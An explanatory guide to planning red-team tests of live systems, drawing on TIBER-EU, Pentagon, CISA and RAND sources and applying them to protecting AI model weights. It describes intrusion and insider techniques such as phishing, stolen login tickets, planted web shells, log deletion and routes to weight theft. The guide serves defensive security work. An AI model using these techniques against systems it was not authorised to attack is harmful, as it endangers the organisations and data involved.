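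Some of the most detailed public rules come from European banking. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to test financial firms on their live production systems, normally about once every three years. TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming. The framework is voluntary, but *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which mirrors it, governs the tests that EU law requires of most large banks, exchanges and payment firms. Firms in other sectors can also use the framework, and an AI developer with a live training cluster faces much the same problem as a bank in testing systems that are in use.

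### Who decides what

| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few of the firm's own staff, sometimes with a supplier's | Sets the scope and flags, manages the risks, can halt the test |
| Test manager | An official from the authority overseeing the test | Checks the scope, the plan and any changes; can refuse to recognise the test |
| Threat intelligence provider | An outside company | Studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios |
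| Red team | Usually an outside company | Plans and carries out the attack |
| Blue team | Everyone else at the firm and its suppliers who defends the systems | Responds to the attack without knowing it is a test |

The firm picks the flags, hires the red team and can halt the attack, so it has several ways to make the test easy. The main safeguard is the test manager, an official who can refuse to recognise a test if someone cheats or breaks its secrecy. The ECB doesn't grade firms as passing or failing, but a firm whose test isn't recognised gets no attestation, the certificate that other EU authorities accept.

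An AI developer that tests itself voluntarily has no such official, but it could give an outsider the same powers. It should preferably do so before anyone chooses the flags, because an easy flag can spoil a test that follows every other rule.

### From the flags to the legal authority

TIBER-EU divides its rules of engagement among a scope document, the contracts with the testers and the red team's test plan. The scope document begins with the firm's critical functions, those whose disruption would seriously harm its finances or services. The ECB suggests including no more than ten. For each system that supports one of these functions, the control team sets the red team at least one goal, called a flag, which may involve copying data, altering it or interrupting a service.

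The wording of a flag determines where the attack ends. If the flag in a test of weight protection is "gain access to the storage server", the red team can stop once it has logged in, and the test provides no evidence about exfiltration. If the flag is a copy of a marked file on a server outside the company, the red team also has to get the file past any monitoring of outgoing traffic.

The list of systems in scope covers only the red team's targets. To reach a target, the team may enter or pass through any part of the firm's computer infrastructure. This is probably the most useful rule in the framework, since real intruders often start on a machine that nobody considers important.

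The firm must explain why it has left any critical function out of the test, and the authority must approve the scope. But these explanations cover only functions, so a forgotten test server that supports no critical function may not appear in the scope document. A stricter document would list every machine the testers must avoid, along with who asked for the exclusion, why, and when it ends. Testers who find a promising route through a machine outside the scope can ask to use it, because the control team lead and the test managers can approve changes during the test.

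The test plan then lists permitted and forbidden techniques, including ethical limits on tricking staff. The red team may use email, telephone and in-person ruses. With the firm's formal consent, it may even enter a building to plant a device on the network. The European Commission's regulation forbids five things:

- unauthorised destruction of equipment belonging to the firm or its suppliers
- uncontrolled modification of their data and systems
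- intentionally compromising the continuity of critical functions
- unauthorised inclusion of systems outside the scope
- unauthorised disclosure of the results

The ECB also wants the contracts to rule out blackmail and threatening or bribing employees.

Some of these bans allow exceptions. Testers may destroy equipment if someone authorises it, and they may modify data in a controlled way. The ban on deliberately interrupting critical functions has no exception, although the regulation also requires at least one threat scenario in which an attacker disrupts a service. Testers presumably have to show that they could disrupt the service without actually doing so.

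The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) lets testers use techniques that are not in the plan, because a plan that listed every permitted technique would make the attack predictable. Changes to the timetable, scope, target systems or flags still need approval.

The rules on data cover whatever the testers see or copy. The plan specifies where the red team's servers are, what protects them and how the testers will secure data as it leaves the firm. The contracts require the testers to meet security standards at least as strict as the firm's own. After the final reports, the testers delete the firm's sensitive material from their machines.

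The plan also gives contact details for every tester and sets up encrypted channels. The testers report at least once a week and ideally every day. They may need to call the control team before taking a flag, since that is often the step that could do the most damage.

The control team can halt a test at any time, temporarily or for good, if anyone raises concerns about damage to a system. The regulation is narrower and lets the control team lead suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that put data, equipment or critical services at risk. In a nuclear exercise, any player can stop the action. A cyber tester can also decide not to run a risky command, but the danger may come from the defenders, whose plans the tester can't see. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) includes defenders shutting down critical servers or reporting the attack to the police among its examples of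 when to pause.

A firm could also misuse the power to halt a test to avoid an embarrassing result. If the red team is close to reaching a flag, the control team could cite a risk of damage as a pretext for stopping. The ECB expects the control team lead to consult the test manager before suspending a test, which makes this harder. It would also help to record the time of each halt, the reason for it and how far the red team had got.

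A similar problem arises when the red team finds a critical vulnerability. The control team may sensibly start fixing it immediately, because real attackers could find it too, but the repair may close the red team's route. If the red team then fails to reach the flag, the report should record how far it got before the repair and whether the rest of the route was open.

Finally, someone with the legal power to authorise the attack must do so. The firm's consent settles many legal questions, but it doesn't allow the testers to break the law or attack systems that belong to someone else. The ECB tells firms to get legal advice on activities such as collecting employees' leaked passwords or sending in people under false identities. Outside testers must carry insurance that covers their misconduct and negligence.

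US military red teams get permission from the chain of command. In 2014, three commands approved standing ground rules that let a red team operate all year, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, a review by the Pentagon's test office. *DoDI 8585.01*, a Department of Defense instruction issued in January 2024, defines the scope and authority of the department's red teams and assigns responsibility for judging the risks. It was meant to fill gaps in earlier guidance, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024).

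### How an off-limits system hides the easiest route

Suppose a company keeps a valuable file on a storage server, and a red team has taken over an employee's laptop. From there, the testers could try to reach the file through a login gateway that requires a hardware security key, or through an old backup server that holds a password for the storage server. The control team puts the backup server off limits because it sometimes crashes when anyone scans it.

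With invented numbers, the chances of success are:

| Route from the laptop | Getting into the first machine | Getting from there to the file | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the login gateway | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Through the backup server | 80% | 90% | 72% |

With the backup server off limits, the red team fails 95 percent of the time and the company looks well protected. A real intruder can try both routes. If success on one route doesn't depend on the other, the chance that both fail is 0.95 × 0.28, or about 27 percent, so the intruder gets the file about 73 percent of the time.

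The numbers are made up, but the pattern is probably common. The backup server runs old software that everyone is afraid to change, and that software makes the server both easy to crash and easy to break into. A rule that protects fragile machines from testers will often exclude the machines a thief would try first.

Before agreeing to an exclusion, planners can draw the network with every off-limits machine included and mark the routes to the flag. They can exclude the canteen menu screen without hiding any risk if it has no connection to anything on those routes, but excluding the backup server hides most of the risk.

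The company could still test half of the route without touching the backup server. An engineer could check which software that server runs and give the red team the stored password. The testers would then find out whether the password opens the storage server and whether anyone notices. The report would have to describe the break-in to the backup server as an assumption, but readers would know that the route exists.

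### Milder rules for four common exclusions

US military red teams have worked under tight restrictions for years. In its *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal year 2021, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, compared the abilities of advanced attackers with what its red teams could imitate. It listed "unrealistic rules of engagement" among the most frequent gaps, along with too little time and too few tools. DOT&E reported that by fiscal year 2023 many commands were making their exercises more realistic, and that red teams could imitate more advanced attackers in some of them.

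The case for excluding fragile systems is the hardest to argue against, since a crash could harm customers who never agreed to a test. But the danger usually comes from particular actions, such as heavy scanning or running code that exploits a software flaw, so the control team can ban those actions and still let testers log in with a stolen password while an engineer stands by. The ECB already tells firms to confirm before a test that they have backups and can restore the systems. Some systems need to be off limits only at certain times. A bank might exclude its accounting system while it prepares its quarterly results, then open it to the red team the following week.

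Testing systems owned by third parties raises the problem of consent. A cloud provider's computers may also serve other customers, who have no say in the test. But excluding the provider leaves out an important part of the defences, and the firm being tested may not know how good that part is. In 2021 the Pentagon's cloud contracts did not allow it to test the providers' infrastructure independently, even though it kept highly sensitive data there. DOT&E wanted those contracts renegotiated. Some contractors had offered joint tests with their own red teams, which DOT&E welcomed as a first step but did not consider equivalent to an independent test.

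It is better to get permission when signing the contract. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) requires every cloud contract to include realistic, independent testing by a certified military red team. This may take time to work, since DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* still described testing in commercial clouds as a challenge. The ECB also recommends contracts that allow tests on a supplier's infrastructure. A few of the supplier's staff can join the control team. A small AI company may struggle to get a large cloud provider to agree. It could ask for the results of the provider's own tests instead, but it should treat those systems as untested by its own red team.

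Destructive actions are easy to ban, but an exercise loses a surprising amount without them. In 2014, commanders usually let red teams break in and copy information but not use it to interfere with the exercise. DOT&E wrote that this restriction was understandable on working networks, but that it could leave people with a false sense of security and denied defenders the chance to respond to a realistic attack. The office made much the same complaint seven years later.

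This problem also arises in tests of weight protection, because a thief who only wants to copy a file still has reason to destroy evidence of the theft. According to DOT&E, the SolarWinds attackers erased signs of their presence and kept their access for months. A red team that is forbidden to delete logs leaves more evidence than a real thief would, which makes the defenders look better at spotting intruders than they are. A milder rule would let the testers prove that they could delete a log entry, and the control team would then hide that entry from the defenders while keeping a copy. For an attack that would shut down a service, the testers could stop after proving they had the necessary access, or carry out the attack on a cyber range.

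Executives' accounts often contain legal advice, personnel matters and plans for deals, which is a good reason to keep testers out of their mail. Fear of embarrassment may be another, much worse reason. If the accounts are off limits, nobody learns whether the help desk would reset the chief executive's password for a confident caller, or whether a founder still has administrator rights from the company's early days. DOT&E found that even one weak password could give an attacker rapid access to a network, particularly if it belonged to a user with elevated privileges.

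The rules could let testers take over an executive's account but not open any messages. Testers would prove their access by finding a harmless message that the control team had placed there. They should choose an executive who doesn't know about the test. TIBER-EU control teams usually include at least one senior executive, and sending that person a deceptive email would show very little.

### Telling a test alarm from a real intrusion

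Real intrusions can happen during a red team test, so the control team needs a way to tell them from alarms the testers set off. This check is called deconfliction, and the control team prepares for it before the simulated attack starts. The ECB asks testers to hand over details of the servers, web domains, emails and file fingerprints they expect to use.

When an alarm reaches the control team, someone compares it with these details. If the alarm matches, and the red team's log shows a tester took the same action at the same time, the control team lets the defenders carry on as if the attack were real. If nothing matches, the control team privately asks the testers whether the activity is theirs. If it isn't, the control team should pause the test so that the defenders have only one intruder to chase.

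The advance list can't always show whether an alarm came from the red team. Testers may set up new domains halfway through a test, and a criminal may use the same widely available tool as the red team, with the same file fingerprint. If the control team can't establish that the red team caused an alarm, it should treat the alarm as real. Doing so may waste a night's work or lead to an awkward conversation with the police, but mistaking a real intrusion for part of the test could give a thief time to leave with the data.

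The control team has to learn about alarms without making the defenders suspicious. The ECB recommends having trusted contacts at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents. The test plan may also bar the control team from visiting certain web domains, because visits could alert the defenders. If a defender asks whether an alarm is a test, the safest answer is always to treat it as real. If the control team denied that it was a test only during real attacks, defenders would soon learn that silence meant a test.

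As at a nuclear plant, advance notice can make the defences look stronger than they are. According to the European Commission's regulation, defenders who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. Knowing about a test could also make them less careful, because an analyst who has heard that a red team is active may dismiss a real alarm as part of the test.

If a defender discovers the test, the control team first looks for a way to continue in secret, which may mean telling only that person. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can work together in what the regulation calls a limited purple teaming exercise. In one version, catch-and-release, the defenders catch the testers and then let them resume the attack. This can show whether the monitoring tools would record the next step, but it is weak evidence that anyone would have noticed the attack without a warning.

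Time spent on this joint work counts towards the regulation's minimum test length. A red team caught in the third week could therefore spend most of the official test period working in the open. The firm's summary report must disclose the joint work, but the attestation doesn't have to mention it, so anyone judging the test should ask for the report as well.

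## Setting the time limit and the starting access

A red team has to stop on a fixed date even if nobody has caught it, while a real thief can keep trying. This fixed period, called the time box, makes the defences look better than they are, because some of the unfinished attacks would have worked with more time.

A red team from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, tested a large organisation with sites across the United States and tried to reach several sensitive business systems (CISA, 2023). At one system, a request for a second proof of identity kept the testers out. For another, they had a workable plan but ran out of time. According to CISA, the organisation never noticed them, so there is little reason to think its staff would have stopped the plan had the test run a few weeks longer. If a report marked both systems "not reached", readers couldn't tell that a defence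 had protected the first while the time limit had protected the second.

### What a 12-week test can catch

Suppose an attacker would need 52 weeks on average to steal a file, and is equally likely to succeed in any week. The chance of success within *t* weeks is then

1 − *e*^(−*t*/52)

where *e* is about 2.718. Over 12 weeks, this comes to about 21 percent. The same attacker has a 63 percent chance in a one-year campaign and an 86 percent chance in two years. A red team that imitates this attacker perfectly will therefore fail in almost four tests out of five, at a company that would probably lose the file within a year.

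A failed attack rules out little. Even if the attacker needed only 4 weeks on average to succeed, the attack would fail in about one 12-week test in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker needs more than a year on average, the red team would have to attack without success for about three years.

Testers also have to divide their time among several attacks, because TIBER-EU requires at least three scenarios. In its field guide *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, the security company mnemonic, which runs these tests, says each scenario gets 4 to 6 weeks, compared with six months to two years for an advanced attacker. In the example, 4 to 6 weeks would give the red team only a 7 to 11 percent chance.

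The assumption that every week is alike is often wrong. A theft usually has stages that have to follow one another, and TIBER-EU test plans divide each scenario into getting in, moving through the network, and carrying out the final task and leaving. Suppose each of these three stages takes a third of a year on average, so that the whole attack still averages 52 weeks:

| Length of the attack | Chance of success if every week is alike | Chance of success with three stages in a row |
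|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 21% | 3% |
| One year | 63% | 58% |
| Two years | 86% | 94% |

An attacker who works in stages is more likely than the other attacker to finish within two years, but almost never finishes in 12 weeks, so a 12-week exercise would miss nearly all of the risk from this attacker.

The formula can also be wrong in the other direction. If a company has left an obvious hole, a competent red team will probably find it in the first two weeks, so most of a test's value may come early. The chance of success also jumps when someone publishes a new software flaw, and drops when defenders find an intruder and close the route. The 21 percent figure shows roughly how large the problem is, but evaluators shouldn't report it as a measurement.

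### More time, more information and leg-ups

TIBER-EU sets a minimum of 12 weeks for active testing, excluding the time for writing the plan and the reports. The European Commission says the length should also depend on the scope, the number of organisations involved and how much information the firm supplies. The *TIBER-NO Operational Guide* from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, suggests 16 weeks in total, with the first four for preparation.

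Some tests last longer, such as SILENTSHIELD, an assessment that CISA ran for about eight months in 2023. CISA spent three of those months working with the organisation's staff, which left five for attacking. Five months would raise the 52-week attacker's chance of success in the example from 21 percent to about 34 percent, so the testers would still miss the attack about two times in three.

A firm can save the testers time by giving them information at the start, such as an overview of each target system and examples of recent attacks. The ECB limits this to information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical constraints. Within that limit, it encourages firms to be generous, because in its experience those that share more relevant information learn more from the test.

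If the testers still get stuck, the control team can give them a leg-up, which is access or information that lets the test continue. The EU regulation allows this only when the testers cannot advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative. The control team and the test manager must both approve. The ECB asks for a plan that states in advance what each leg-up contains, who will grant it and by what date. Without a date, a firm could protect itself by delaying the leg-up, for example by taking three weeks to provide a password.

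The three kinds of leg-up, in mnemonic's order of preference, are information, assistance with a task, and access. In one test, mnemonic's testers controlled a server that certain powerful administrators used only occasionally. The control team had another administrator with the same permissions log in, and the testers stole that person's login ticket. This saved them from waiting for one of the usual administrators and, unlike asking for a password, left the traces of a real theft for the defenders to find.

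Under Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023), a leg-up may not hand over the flag, because that leaves nothing more to learn, or switch off a security control, because the test would no longer measure the firm's real defences. Testers may receive a lesser prize along the way, such as a set of passwords, if they still have work to do afterwards.

Some permitted leg-ups are still very large. In another scenario of the test with the stolen login ticket, mnemonic's red team spent weeks looking for a way into a few web servers, and information about the servers didn't help. The control team then planted a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder run commands on a server, and the red team used it to complete the scenario. The firm learned a lot about what would follow such a break-in, but it got no evidence that anyone could have broken in.

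### How an unlogged or oversized leg-up spoils the result

In the three-stage example, the red team has a 3 percent chance of reaching the flag in 12 weeks without help. If the control team gives it a way in, two stages remain and the chance rises to 15 percent. If the control team also gives it an administrator's password that completes the second stage, the chance rises to 50 percent.

If the testers reach the flag and nobody has logged the help they received, the board will conclude that an outsider could steal the file in three months. It may then spend money on keeping intruders out when the weakness is further inside. If the report lists both forms of help, the same result supports the much narrower but still useful conclusion that someone who already has that password has a good chance of stealing the file.

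Two tests that CISA described in August 2026 show how easily an account of a test can leave out a leg-up given to the testers. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, three employees at Organization B clicked on malicious links, and the security staff cut off their computers after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which ended the testers' access. The organisation's IT staff then ran the testers' program on a chosen machine so that the test could continue.

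The testers eventually took full control of the networks at both organisations. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reported this accurately, but anyone who read only the headline would think that outsiders had both broken into Organization B, a water utility, and taken control of its network. The industry's security information centre was much more positive in WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), whose full title includes "Encouraging Results". Both headlines are defensible, because the security staff stopped the testers' emails from working but the defences inside the network failed to stop a program that the staff's colleagues had let in.

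Norges Bank includes a similar leg-up, the "accomplice clicker", in which someone at the firm knowingly runs the testers' program. Its example applies when too few employees fall for the emails, not when technical controls block the attack. At Organization B, employees did fall for the emails, and the defenders dealt with the result. The leg-up there therefore overrode a defence that had just worked, and a fair report has to credit the defenders for that defence.

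mnemonic logs each leg-up given to the testers, recording what they received, why they needed it, which advantage of a real attacker it replaces and what they had to try first. In a test of weight protection, an entry might read: "Names of the servers that store the weights, given on day 31 after a week of searching, to replace time a thief would spend mapping the network." The testers may not carry a leg-up from one scenario into another, even if they need the same help in both.

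The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) calls for the use of leg-ups to be reported even in the short summary for senior managers. It also lets testers describe how much further they could have gone with a real attacker's time and resources. This is a sensible way to report an attack that ran out of time, provided the testers separate what they did from what they think they could have done.

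### Starting with a foothold

In an assumed breach test, the red team has some access inside the organisation from the first day. The security company SpecterOps starts all its red-team tests this way. Its *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) defends this as a deliberate choice and "not a shortcut", because getting in can use up much of the available time.

Planners begin by choosing an attacker and asking what that attacker could plausibly have obtained. For a company that wants to protect model weights, three footholds are worth considering:

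| Foothold | Attack it represents | What it tests well | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked staff laptop | Theft from a car or a hotel | Disk encryption and what the laptop can reach | How soon its owner would report the loss |
| Contractor's account | A break-in at a supplier | Limits on outsiders' access and alarms for unusual use | The supplier's own defences |
| Researcher's login and security key | Stolen credentials or a dishonest researcher | Controls on copying weights | How hard the credentials are to steal |

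The control team then has to make the foothold look ordinary. Norges Bank recommends opening the account through the usual process and giving it a plausible department, manager and group memberships. It warns against using the testers' real names, since a defender could look them up and find that they work in security. If defenders recognise a test account, they may watch it unusually closely or ignore it as harmless, and either reaction distorts the result. The control team can also reuse the account of someone who has just left, or open accounts months ahead so that they build up a normal history.

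When the test begins, the control team gives the testers the foothold and records exactly what access it provides. The testers then explore the network and try to gain more access and reach the flag. They can spend the full 12 weeks inside the network, where a company that has concentrated on keeping people out may have done little testing. The result should always include the starting point, as in "from a contractor's account, the testers reached the weight store in five weeks, and the defenders noticed them in the fourth week".

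Planners have to choose starting access that fits the question the exercise is meant to answer. An accounts employee's laptop can test whether the company keeps its office network separate from the training cluster. If the testers start with a cluster administrator's laptop, they are already past that separation, so the exercise can't test it.

### Simulated insiders

A dishonest employee has more than a foothold, because they know where things are, have permission to be there and may have years to plan.

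Nuclear exercises simulate part of insider access with an informant. The NRC tells planners to account for information from an insider when they brief the mock attackers. A passive insider only supplies information, while an active insider also takes part in the attack, for example by opening a gate or disabling an alarm. The public version of the design basis threat includes both.

The passive role is easy to stage, because a controller can give the attackers a list of the guards' patrol times. Deciding what the informant would know is harder. A guard could describe the shift changes, but an engineer would be more helpful in finding the right pump.

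An active insider is harder to simulate because players aren't allowed to operate plant equipment. A controller could announce that an alarm has failed and see how well the guards manage without it, but that wouldn't test whether anyone would have noticed a colleague tampering with it. Noticing the tampering may be the best chance of stopping such an attack.

In a cyber test, an information leg-up can simulate a passive insider. A dishonest administrator might switch off security controls, so testers simulating an active insider should be allowed to do the same. This seems to conflict with the rule against switching off controls, but it differs from the control team secretly stopping the logging, which would remove a defence. When a tester stops the logging with an administrator's real permissions, the test shows whether those permissions are too broad and whether anyone responds. The control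 team would have to agree to this beforehand and keep a separate copy of the logs.

The most useful insider test for an AI developer probably starts with a researcher's real permissions. The control team picks a research role and copies its permissions exactly, including any forgotten old ones. A tester may have to join the company as a new employee. The tester does ordinary work for a few weeks so that the monitoring tools have a normal pattern to compare with later behaviour. The tester then tries to copy the target file, first with those permissions alone and afterwards with hacking tools.

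If the permissions alone are enough, the test may end within an afternoon. The company should still record this as a finding about its access rules, even though the red team needed no clever techniques. Otherwise, the main interest is in how the defenders respond to the red team's next steps.

A newcomer can't match what a researcher has learned in three years, so the tester may need a researcher on the control team to explain how people move files in practice. The test also doesn't measure whether colleagues would notice a change in someone they know well. Studying how an outsider might recruit a real employee requires other methods.

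### Does assumed breach concede too much?

A manager who has spent heavily on keeping intruders out can fairly complain about a test that starts the red team inside. The company gets no credit for its strongest defences. The red team may also reach the flag from a position no real attacker would hold, and the resulting report could frighten the board into fixing the wrong thing.

SpecterOps replies that breaches are a matter of "when, not if". This is nearly true for some footholds. If a company has 500 employees, and a thief has a 1 percent chance each year of getting any given employee's laptop or password, the chance of getting at least one within a year is about 99 percent. A red team that starts with an ordinary employee's access therefore has almost no advantage over a real attacker who has a year to get in.

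A test that starts with rare, well-guarded access concedes much more to the attacker. If only three people can administer the weight store, and the same 1 percent risk applies to each, a thief has about a 3 percent chance per year of getting one of their logins. The test can still be worthwhile because the damage would be so large, but the company shouldn't treat the result as a forecast.

The objection therefore applies only to some starting points, and planners can answer it by writing down how a real attacker would get the foothold and roughly how likely that is. They can also test the outer defences separately, although combining the two results takes some care. CISA rightly tested Organization B's outer defences first. The testers tried to get in by email, and the organisation gave them access only after the defenders had stopped them.

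### What AI-assisted attackers change

An attacker who uses AI agents can search stolen files, study software for flaws and try many routes at once, day and night. People who test for 12 weeks without such tools reproduce a much smaller share of this attacker's effort than of the effort of a team without them.

Suppose the tools let the 52-week attacker work four times as fast. The attacker's average time to success falls to 13 weeks, and the chance of success within a year rises from 63 to 98 percent. A red team without the tools would still succeed in 21 percent of 12-week tests, because it would do in 12 weeks only what the attacker could now do in three. With the same tools, it would succeed in about 60 percent.

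AI doesn't speed up every part of an attack. An AI agent still has to wait for an administrator to log in or an employee to open an email, and copying a very large file may be slow whoever does it. If half of the 52 weeks were waiting time, doing the rest four times as fast would reduce the average only to about 32 weeks, and a red team with the tools would succeed in about 31 percent of tests. Defenders can use AI too, which may lengthen the attack again.

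Response times that CISA published in August 2026 suggest that an attacker's speed could matter most in the minutes before defenders cut off an infected computer. Organization B's staff took between 2 and 20 minutes to cut off each one. A human attacker who was asleep or busy when the employee clicked would have missed the opportunity. An AI agent could start within seconds and use the remaining time to collect passwords or spread to another machine. The figures don't prove that an agent would have got further, but testers could find out by letting their software act as soon as someone clicks.

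Planners will also have to revise the conditions for leg-ups. In mnemonic's test, the red team had to search for a week before it received the addresses of its target systems, and attack from outside for two weeks before it got the web shell. If an attacker with AI agents could find those addresses in a day, making the testers search for a week wastes six days of the test. Planners should set new waiting periods for each test. The test report should also name the AI models and tools the testers used, so that readers a year later can judge how much of a current attacker's work the 12 weeks represented.

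## Standing in for bribery, coercion and other attacks that testers may not carry out

Even a red team with a year to work and its own AI agents can't use some of a foreign intelligence service's most useful methods, such as paying a researcher to copy a file or threatening the researcher's children. Testers can get some evidence about these attacks in other ways, but most of it is about what would happen after the bribe or threat had worked.

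### Why a company can't authorise these attacks

A company can't consent on behalf of its employees' families, its suppliers or the telephone company, and no contract makes a violent crime legal.

| Method | Main barrier | Closest substitute | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Criminal law if the deal is real; employment law and ethics if it is staged | Give testers the access the employee has | Whether anyone would take the money |
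| Blackmail | Criminal law | The same access, plus a discussion of how staff would get help | Whether the victim would report it |
| Threats to families | Criminal law; relatives never agreed to take part | A discussion of how the company would protect them | How long a frightened employee would keep quiet |
| Planting an employee for years | Employment and privacy law, cost | A tester in a real job for a few weeks | Whether vetting would catch a trained agent |
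| Wiretapping | Interception and privacy law | A harmless device hidden on the company's premises | What an eavesdropper elsewhere would learn |
| Tampering with a supplier's products | Criminal law, risk to other customers | An audit, or a harmless change to equipment the company owns | Whether the supplier would notice |
| Breaking into firms that haven't consented | Computer crime law | Give testers the access that firm has | How hard the firm is to break into |
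| Lethal force | Criminal law, ethics | A mock raid with simulated weapons | How people behave when the danger is real |

Bribery is the least clear-cut of these attacks. A company could probably hire an actor to offer staff money for a worthless file. But if someone accepted, it would have to decide whether to dismiss them for giving in to a temptation it had created. RAND does include occasional integrity testing of employees at SL4. It finds that at least some forms of testing deter misconduct, though it is unclear how well they predict behaviour.

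A staged bribe also tests an employee's response to only one cover story. Real recruiters seldom say whom they work for, and RAND notes that they can tailor their claimed identity and aims to the employee's beliefs. Someone who would never sell secrets to a foreign government might help a stranger who claimed to be campaigning for openness.

### How much of RAND's list testers can try

RAND's list of 38 routes to model weights gives a rough idea of how much a test leaves out. RAND didn't sort the routes by what a company can authorise, and a lawyer might move several of them, but a reasonable division is:

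- **Eight that testers can't carry out for real:** bribes, extortion, financial or legal pressure on the whole organisation, armed break-in, military takeover, backdoors planted in other firms' security products, theft of outsiders' secret keys, and deliberate sabotage of machine-learning software from outside suppliers.
- **Eight that they can carry out in part:** tricking staff, placing a job candidate, misusing access the organisation has approved, eavesdropping, getting at devices away from the office, and attacks through suppliers' equipment, suppliers' code or vendors who hold information.
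- **Twenty-two that they can carry out with permission:** mostly attacks on the company's own software, passwords and buildings. One of these, a large stock of zero-days (software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about), is beyond any ordinary red team's budget.

The first two groups include all five of RAND's human-intelligence routes and all three of its supply-chain routes. RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. A company that stopped all 22 attacks testers can try would therefore still have learned little about the other 16.

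Expert opinion doesn't substitute very well for testing these attacks. The specialists RAND consulted in 2024 mostly agreed about digital attacks, but their views on suppliers, physical break-ins and human intelligence varied widely. They did generally agree that insiders were a significant risk.

In a later RAND study of the theft of algorithmic insights (the research ideas and techniques behind AI models), Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected ratings from 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025. The experts judged human-intelligence threats highly feasible for attackers at every level, from OC1 to OC5. The rating for OC1 is surprising if it means that an amateur with $1,000 can run spies.

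The study's examples make the rating easier to believe. The study lists former employees and social engineering among the routes open to even the weakest attackers, but not bribery or extortion. It also raises concerns about staff who talk too freely at conferences. Only three of the participants had expertise in human-intelligence attacks, so the rating is better evidence of widespread concern than of how often such attacks succeed.

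The finding applies only partly to weights. A researcher can explain a training technique in conversation but can't recite terabytes of numbers. A spy who wants the weights needs the researcher's access to the file, so the company's technical controls, which a red team can test, could still stop the theft.

### Granting the access a bribe would buy

From SL3 upwards, RAND wants red teams to receive employee credentials and almost any other access that would let them test a different part of the system. The control team can stand in for a bribe by giving the testers one employee's powers, as in a test with a simulated insider. The result might be that an attacker with the help of one person who can copy weights could get the file out in two weeks.

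The chance of finding such a person is a separate question. RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows no more than 20 people to make copies of the weights. If a recruiter has a chance *p* of winning over each of them, independently, then the chance of recruiting at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

and the chance of recruiting at least two is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ − 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹

| Chance of recruiting each person | At least one of the 20 | At least two of the 20 |
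|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 6% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% |

Requiring two people to approve every copy therefore helps a great deal, provided nobody can bypass the rule. The red team should first try to bypass it with one person's account. If the control team hands over two accounts at the start, the testers can satisfy the rule and won't learn whether it works. The table probably also overstates how much the rule helps, because the first recruit could point out a colleague who is in debt or angry with the company.

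No exercise can show whether the true chance of recruitment is 2 percent, 5 percent or something else. Evaluators should report what the testers did with the access, and keep any estimate of that chance separate.

The same approach works for a supplier's product with a hidden backdoor. RAND asks SL3 systems to have two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if everything else fails, and wants testers to attack each layer separately. The control team can let the red team past the firewall, as though the firewall's manufacturer were working for the attacker, and see whether the next layer stops them.

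### Announcements, discussions, volunteers and audits

A controller can announce an event that testers may not stage, such as the arrival of hostile code in a supplier's latest update. The defenders then have to find the affected machines and decide what to shut down. This tests their response but not their ability to discover the code. In a secret test, it is best to save the announcement for the end, because defenders might believe it and take the whole training cluster offline, or disbelieve it and realize that a test is under way.

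Threats to families are better suited to a tabletop exercise, in which managers and security staff talk through a situation. Suppose a researcher reports that a stranger has threatened a relative. The participants have to decide whom to call, who will protect the relative and whether the researcher keeps access to the weights. If company policy is to suspend anyone who reports a threat, staff have a good reason to keep quiet. An hour's discussion may be enough to reveal that problem, but it can't show what a frightened person would do.

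Volunteers can help test whether staff report improper offers. Employees could agree to receive such an offer from a stranger at some time in the next six months, and the control team could count how many report it and how quickly. RAND recommends that security teams make similar attempts to see whether staff report them. Volunteers are probably more careful than their colleagues and know to expect an offer, so a perfect score would be weak evidence about everyone else. If only half of them reported it, however, the company should be alarmed.

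An audit usually stands in for an attack on a supplier. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. An audit can show which protections a supplier has on the day of the visit, but it is unlikely to expose a dishonest engineer there. It may also need to cover the supplier's own suppliers. In 2022, intruders got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of its vendors, and could then access 366 of Okta's customers.

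The company can test its checks on deliveries more directly by harmlessly altering a device it has bought, putting it back among the incoming equipment and seeing whether inspectors notice. It can also hide a dummy microphone before a routine sweep for unauthorised devices. The dummy should be hard to find, because real ones can be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. It contained a listening device powered by radio waves beamed from outside, and the Americans didn't discover it until 1952.

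### Learning from spies who were caught

Past espionage cases are the only evidence here about real bribes, threats and betrayals. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America, and the FBI's Robert Hanssen, who claimed he spied purely for money. A company that looked only for employees with money troubles might have noticed someone like Hanssen but would probably have missed someone like Montes.

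Planners can go through a past case step by step to see which of their own controls would have stopped it and to find realistic actions for the red team. For example, if a spy relied on copying files outside working hours, a tester with the same access can try that.

Cases are much less useful for estimating how often spies succeed. RAND quotes a US Department of Defense finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. That figure excludes people who were never caught, and they may well have behaved less suspiciously. National security experts also told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

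### The Iowa courthouse arrests

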